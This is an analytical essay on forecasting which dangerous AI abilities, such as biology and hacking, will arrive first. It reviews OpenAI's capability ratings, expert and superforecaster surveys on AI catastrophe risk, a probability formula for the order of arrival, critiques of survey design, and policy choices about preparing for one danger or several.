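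Biology reached High first, about seven months before hacking. The respondents did not predict this order, since they only considered whether hacking would reach Medium. A simpler forecast, that the abilities already at Medium would reach High first, would have been right about biology and hacking. The separate expert surveys would not have helped much, because the median respondent in one expected AI to match top virologists after 2030, and the median cybersecurity expert expected it to help hackers with the hardest part of a worm in 2031.

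OpenAI gave a better warning about hacking. GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Axios reports that the company announced in December that it was preparing as if each new model could reach High. If the February date is right, a model reached High within about two months of that announcement.

Hacking then overtook biology by reaching Critical first. That reversal depends partly on a change in the wording of the hacking threshold. In 2023, one way to reach Critical was to find and exploit flaws in all software. By August 2026, the requirement was to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is easier. Astra might still have qualified under the old rules, because the other way to reach Critical had hardly changed: carrying out new kinds of attack given only a goal.

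The levels are also harder to reach in some subjects than in others. A model could reach High in biology by helping a person with basic training, while in hacking it had to act without a person's help. Models may therefore have reached High in biology first because OpenAI set a lower threshold there. Hacking also has an advantage under Wei's rule about tasks that are easy to check, because a computer can tell within seconds whether an attack on a test system worked, while many predictions in biology need a laboratory experiment to check them.

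## How far should current forecasts of the next danger be trusted?

Most of the 2026 forecasts about AI's dangers are about harm, such as deaths and financial losses, and few are about which dangerous ability AI will gain next. But nearly all the forecasts that anyone has graded so far were about abilities. An ability does harm only if somebody misuses or loses control of it and the defences fail, so a good record of predicting abilities is weak evidence of skill at predicting harm.

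### What forecasters expect

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, answered questions about major risks from AI. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was a one in four chance it would come by 2031. For the experts, that implies an overall chance of about 16% by 2031.

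Panellists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI had introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, while transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. The ranking covers causes rather than abilities, and a power grid could fail without AI gaining any new ability if its operators trusted a mediocre AI system too much.

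*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, also ranked risks by harm. In the study, 272 specialists rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, they saw each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity if nobody takes new precautions.

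| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the top few risks reliably. The results also don't show whether biology or hacking will become dangerous first, because the "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities" categories each include both. The ranking also changed with the question. Overreliance on AI came eighth when participants named their top concerns, but twentieth when they rated severity. Everyone could name three top concerns, while participants rated severity only for risks they knew about.

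The two panels' numbers are hard to reconcile. Saeri and colleagues' participants gave weapons and cyberattacks alone a 21% chance of catastrophe by 2030, while LEAP's experts gave an AI disaster of any kind only about a 16% chance by 2031, even though 50 deaths would have been enough to count. Differences in method may explain part of the gap. Saeri and colleagues reported averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reported medians. Saeri and colleagues also counted harms to rights and democracy, and they had participants divide 100 points among five levels of harm, which may encourage people to leave a few points on the worst one. Their participants gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even assuming that governments and companies took sensible precautions.

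AI Digest's survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January, mainly collected forecasts of AI ability. According to the AI Futures Project, people predicted benchmark scores and uplift, along with companies' revenue and public opinion. Most of these forecasts can't be graded until the year is over.

### A forecast of harm that people can check

LEAP's panel also predicted how much Americans will report losing to cybercrime, which can be checked against the FBI's annual figures. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about double the $10.3 billion of 2022. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly.

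Both forecasts are below the existing trend. If losses kept growing as they did from 2022 to 2025, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The experts may be right that growth will slow, since few things double every three years for long. But extending the trend beat most individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, and the panel did not cite better defences as a reason for its medians. Many panellists argued instead that AI gives attackers the advantage.

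Predictions about how people will respond to harm are harder to grade. In 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents would prompt the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. The UN Security Council discussed AI risks on 23 September, but the graders could not establish that an attack had led to an emergency debate. They marked the prediction partly correct.

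### How uncertain dates make an uncertain order

Suppose a forecaster's median estimates are that AI will gain dangerous ability A in two years and dangerous ability B in four. Each ability is as likely to arrive before its estimated date as after it, so B could still come first.

The calculation treats each wait as log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. A wait half as long as the median is then about as surprising as one twice as long. Call the medians m_A and m_B, and let s be the spread of the logarithms, which is the same for both. The correlation between them, r, measures how far the two waits tend to be short or long together. The chance that B comes first is:

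P(B first) = Φ(−ln(m_B/m_A) / √(2s²(1−r)))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The formula comes from subtracting the logarithm of A's wait from the logarithm of B's. This difference averages ln(m_B/m_A) and has variance s² + s² − 2rs², or 2s²(1−r). B comes first when the difference is negative.

A spread of 0.8 is realistic. It gives ability A an 80% chance of arriving between about nine months and five and a half years from now. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 were about as uncertain about when AI would write a good history essay.

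For medians of two and four years, ln(4/2) is 0.69. If the waits are unrelated, r is 0 and the denominator is √1.28, or 1.13, so the chance of a reversal is Φ(−0.61), or about 27%. If r is 0.5, the denominator is 0.8 and the chance falls to Φ(−0.87), or about 19%. The table gives results for other medians with the same spread.

| Median waits | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 years | 44% | 41% | 36% |
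| 2 and 4 years | 27% | 19% | 9% |
| 1 and 4 years | 11% | 4% | Under 1% |

Two abilities that forecasters expect in five and six years are therefore almost equally likely to arrive in either order. Adding more candidates also makes the favourite less likely to come first. If a third ability also has a median of four years and all three arrival times are independent, the chance that A comes first drops from 73% to 59%.

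### Shared causes and separate surprises

More computing power and better training methods tend to make AI better at biology, hacking and programming together. These shared causes raise r because they shorten or lengthen several waits at once. If they made all progress twice as fast, every wait would halve and the order would stay the same.

A surprise in one field affects only one of the waits, so the more such surprises are possible, the lower r is. For example, developers might find a way to train models on hacking exercises that a computer can score, which would do little for work in a biology laboratory. Biologists might find that beginners need far more manual skill than anyone thought, which would delay the biological danger but not the hacking one.

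If each wait's variance is the sum of a part shared across fields and a part specific to its field, then r is the shared part's fraction of the total. The field-specific part is s²(1−r). The shared part drops out of the formula, so forecasters can be badly wrong about how fast AI is improving overall and still get the order right.

Predicting the order of dangers correctly is less useful if they all arrive sooner than expected. Suppose danger A is expected in two years and danger B in four. If progress were four times as fast as expected, A would arrive in six months and B in a year. People who had planned to deal with A and then spend two years preparing for B would have only six months to prepare.

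The 27% may also be too low, because forecasters disagree with each other. Murphy and colleagues found that this disagreement and forecasters' own uncertainty each accounted for roughly half of the total variation across LEAP's early questions. If 0.8 is one forecaster's own spread, adding equal variance for disagreement raises the spread to about 1.13. The chance of a reversal then rises from 27% to 33% if the waits are unrelated, and from 19% to 27% if their correlation is 0.5.

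All these figures are based on the assumptions that both abilities will arrive eventually and that everyone agrees on what counts as arrival. The second assumption can be wrong. In OpenAI's ratings, hacking leads biology at the Critical level partly because the threshold's wording changed.

### A disputed question about the speed of progress

LEAP's estimates of catastrophe depend heavily on how fast the panellists assume AI will improve. They were asked about AI leading to the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. By 2100, the chances were 2% and 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall estimate as 0.3% by 2030.

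To use these numbers, a reader needs to know how likely rapid progress is. For its first report, in November 2025, LEAP asked its panel to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each of three descriptions of progress at the end of 2030. The report presented the average answer for the "rapid" scenario, 23%, as the average expert's estimate of its probability, which the panel had not been asked for.

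Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared this to an election. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, gave the example of an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. The expert also thinks there is a 90% chance that most panellists will recognise rapid progress if it happens, and a 20% chance that most will wrongly conclude that it happened if it didn't. By these estimates, the chance that the panel picks "rapid" is 36% (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2).

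The panel was asked for a share of votes rather than that probability, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. Others probably misread it too, since the descriptions ran to more than three pages, and nobody can now tell which question each person answered.

Within three weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the design because it lets researchers score the forecasts in 2030 even if people disagree then about how fast progress has been. Ezra Karger, also on the team, pointed out that other evidence supported the report's main findings. Both points are fair, since this was one question out of 18, but it was also one of the few about AI progress as a whole. titotal suggested asking for the probability directly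 and adding a separate question that researchers could score.

Bouchard also objected that the panel had no option for very little progress. Even in the "slow" scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and household robots loaded dishwashers in some homes. Bouchard put the chance of such abilities by the end of 2030 at well below one in 1,000. That estimate now looks far too low for the mental tasks. The slow scenario also had people making almost all scientific breakthroughs, and AI has already gone further than that in mathematics. It is still unclear whether the household robots will arrive by the end of 2030.

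The criticism of the options is still valid as a point about survey design, because the choices offered tend to influence people's answers. But events have reversed the practical worry. If AI has already surpassed parts of the slow scenario, the 0.08% estimate is for a future that may no longer be possible.

Estimates of small probabilities also depend on the format of the question. Bouchard cites an earlier Forecasting Research Institute survey on human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% among people who answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million among people who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Murphy replied that this was a known problem with measuring very low probabilities and that LEAP was testing for such effects. The problem is still a good reason not to read much into the difference between 0.3% and 1%.

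### Does the past record carry over?

Past forecasts have mostly erred in the same direction, which is the best argument for correcting today's. Forecasters underestimated AI on mathematics benchmarks in 2022, on hacking in 2025 and on time horizons in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and readers would have done well to assume that anything these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

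Moving every forecast date forward by the same proportion leaves the order unchanged, so it cannot show which danger comes first. To correct the order, a forecaster needs to know which kinds of task people misjudge. Mental and manual work may be two of them, since experts have repeatedly predicted dates that were too late for mental work and too early for manual work. Correcting for this would move hacking ahead of any biological threat that depends on laboratory skill.

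However, little evidence supports any correction. Most of the 2022 tournament's questions are still unresolved, and many of the resolved ones were about energy, weapons or disease. Many of the wrong forecasts about AI may also come from a single mistake about language models, which would make them weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors.

The errors also vary by subject. The virologists who forecast the results of the laboratory trial overestimated how well people using AI would do, while AI Digest's respondents were close on several benchmarks in 2025. Forecasters who learned from the misses of 2022 may already be predicting earlier dates, and adjusting those dates again would make them less accurate.

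The forecasts also come from different people. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk because generalists would not know enough to compare 24 technical subjects, but acknowledge that their panel has no record of accurate forecasting. They add that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried.

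The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions could help identify whose views on catastrophe to adopt. It divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The most accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the rest. Every correlation between accuracy and estimated risk was close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

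Forecasting skill may still be relevant to long-term risk. The tournament's 38 answered questions measure ability only roughly, so a modest relationship could have gone unnoticed. Someone who is good at predicting the price of hydrogen may also have no special insight into AI. But the result means that neither side can claim that the accurate forecasters agree with it. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that human-level general AI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

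Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), AI models update a set of risk estimates every week. Unlike Saeri and colleagues' ranking, it lists biology and hacking separately. Alexander is less sure how well AI systems handle conditional questions, such as how much rapid progress would raise the risk of a disaster. Human forecasters face the same difficulty, because only one scenario will happen and nobody can check the forecasts for the others.

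### Preparing for several dangers at once

A government that prepares for several dangers doesn't have to know the order in which they will arrive. This works best when one precaution helps against all of them. Saeri and colleagues give the examples of securing a model's files and filtering users' requests and the model's answers, since the same model could help with both hacking and weapons. Their participants thought practical, affordable precautions would cut the chance of a catastrophe caused by weapons and cyberattacks from 21% to 12%, and the chance of one caused by dangerous capabilities by about as much.

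Some organisations already work this way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* draws on the federation's meetings with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, about AI's effects on several areas of security, including biology and hacking. *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out five scenarios, from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, so that governments can check whether a policy would work in all of them.

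Preparing for both dangers spreads money and staff thinly. A law that requires DNA suppliers to screen orders does nothing to protect a hospital's computers, and a country that half-finishes both projects may not be safe from either danger.

### Acting on test results instead of dates

Companies can also decide in advance what they will do when a model reaches a certain score. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a High rating brings extra safeguards. This helps because nobody needs to forecast which danger will come first, or when. If a model reaches the threshold for hacking before the one for biology, the safeguards for hacking start first.

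A rule based on a test only works if the test measures the right thing. A rule based on the written virology test would have taken effect by early 2025, while one based on beginners' success in a laboratory might not have taken effect at all. Companies also usually run the tests themselves, so they could be tempted to hold back a high score. Some of AI Digest's respondents expected this to happen in 2025, but Epoch AI thinks they overestimated companies' reluctance to report high scores.

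Safeguards also take time to build, so the threshold has to be well below the dangerous level. By early 2026 the length of hacking tasks that AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, a rate that amounts to almost sixfold growth in a year. If a safeguard takes a year to prepare, work on it should start when AI can complete tasks about one-sixth as long as the dangerous ones. Choosing that point requires forecasting how fast AI will progress, but not which danger will come first.

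Governments may act later than companies. The median expert and the median superforecaster on LEAP's panel both gave an even chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released both models, so the order did not count as a restriction on initial release.

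### Concentrating on one danger

Spending most of the money on guarding against the danger most likely to come first makes sense when a partial defence is nearly useless. For example, if only some suppliers screen DNA orders, a buyer turned away by one can try another that doesn't. By contrast, each software repair helps by itself, and the most important ones can be made first.

The formula gives a rough test for whether to spend the whole budget on one danger or split it between two. Suppose A and B would do equal harm, and a government could move its money to the other danger once the first had arrived. If B has a 27% chance of coming first, spending everything on A has a 73% chance of giving full protection. Splitting the budget equally is better if half the money buys more than 73% of full protection against each danger. With a correlation of 0.5, half the money has to buy more than 81%.

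Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that almost all the AI leaders its journalists asked in private named an engineered pathogen as their greatest worry. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who signed an open letter calling for more safeguards against biological weapons.

LEAP's panel thought deliberate weaponisation was less likely to cause the first major disaster than cyberattacks or failing infrastructure. That is compatible with the leaders' view, because they said what worried them most, and a pathogen could kill far more people than most cyberattacks. Under the same assumptions as before, a danger with only a 27% chance of coming first is the better one to concentrate on if it would do more than 2.7 times as much harm as the other.
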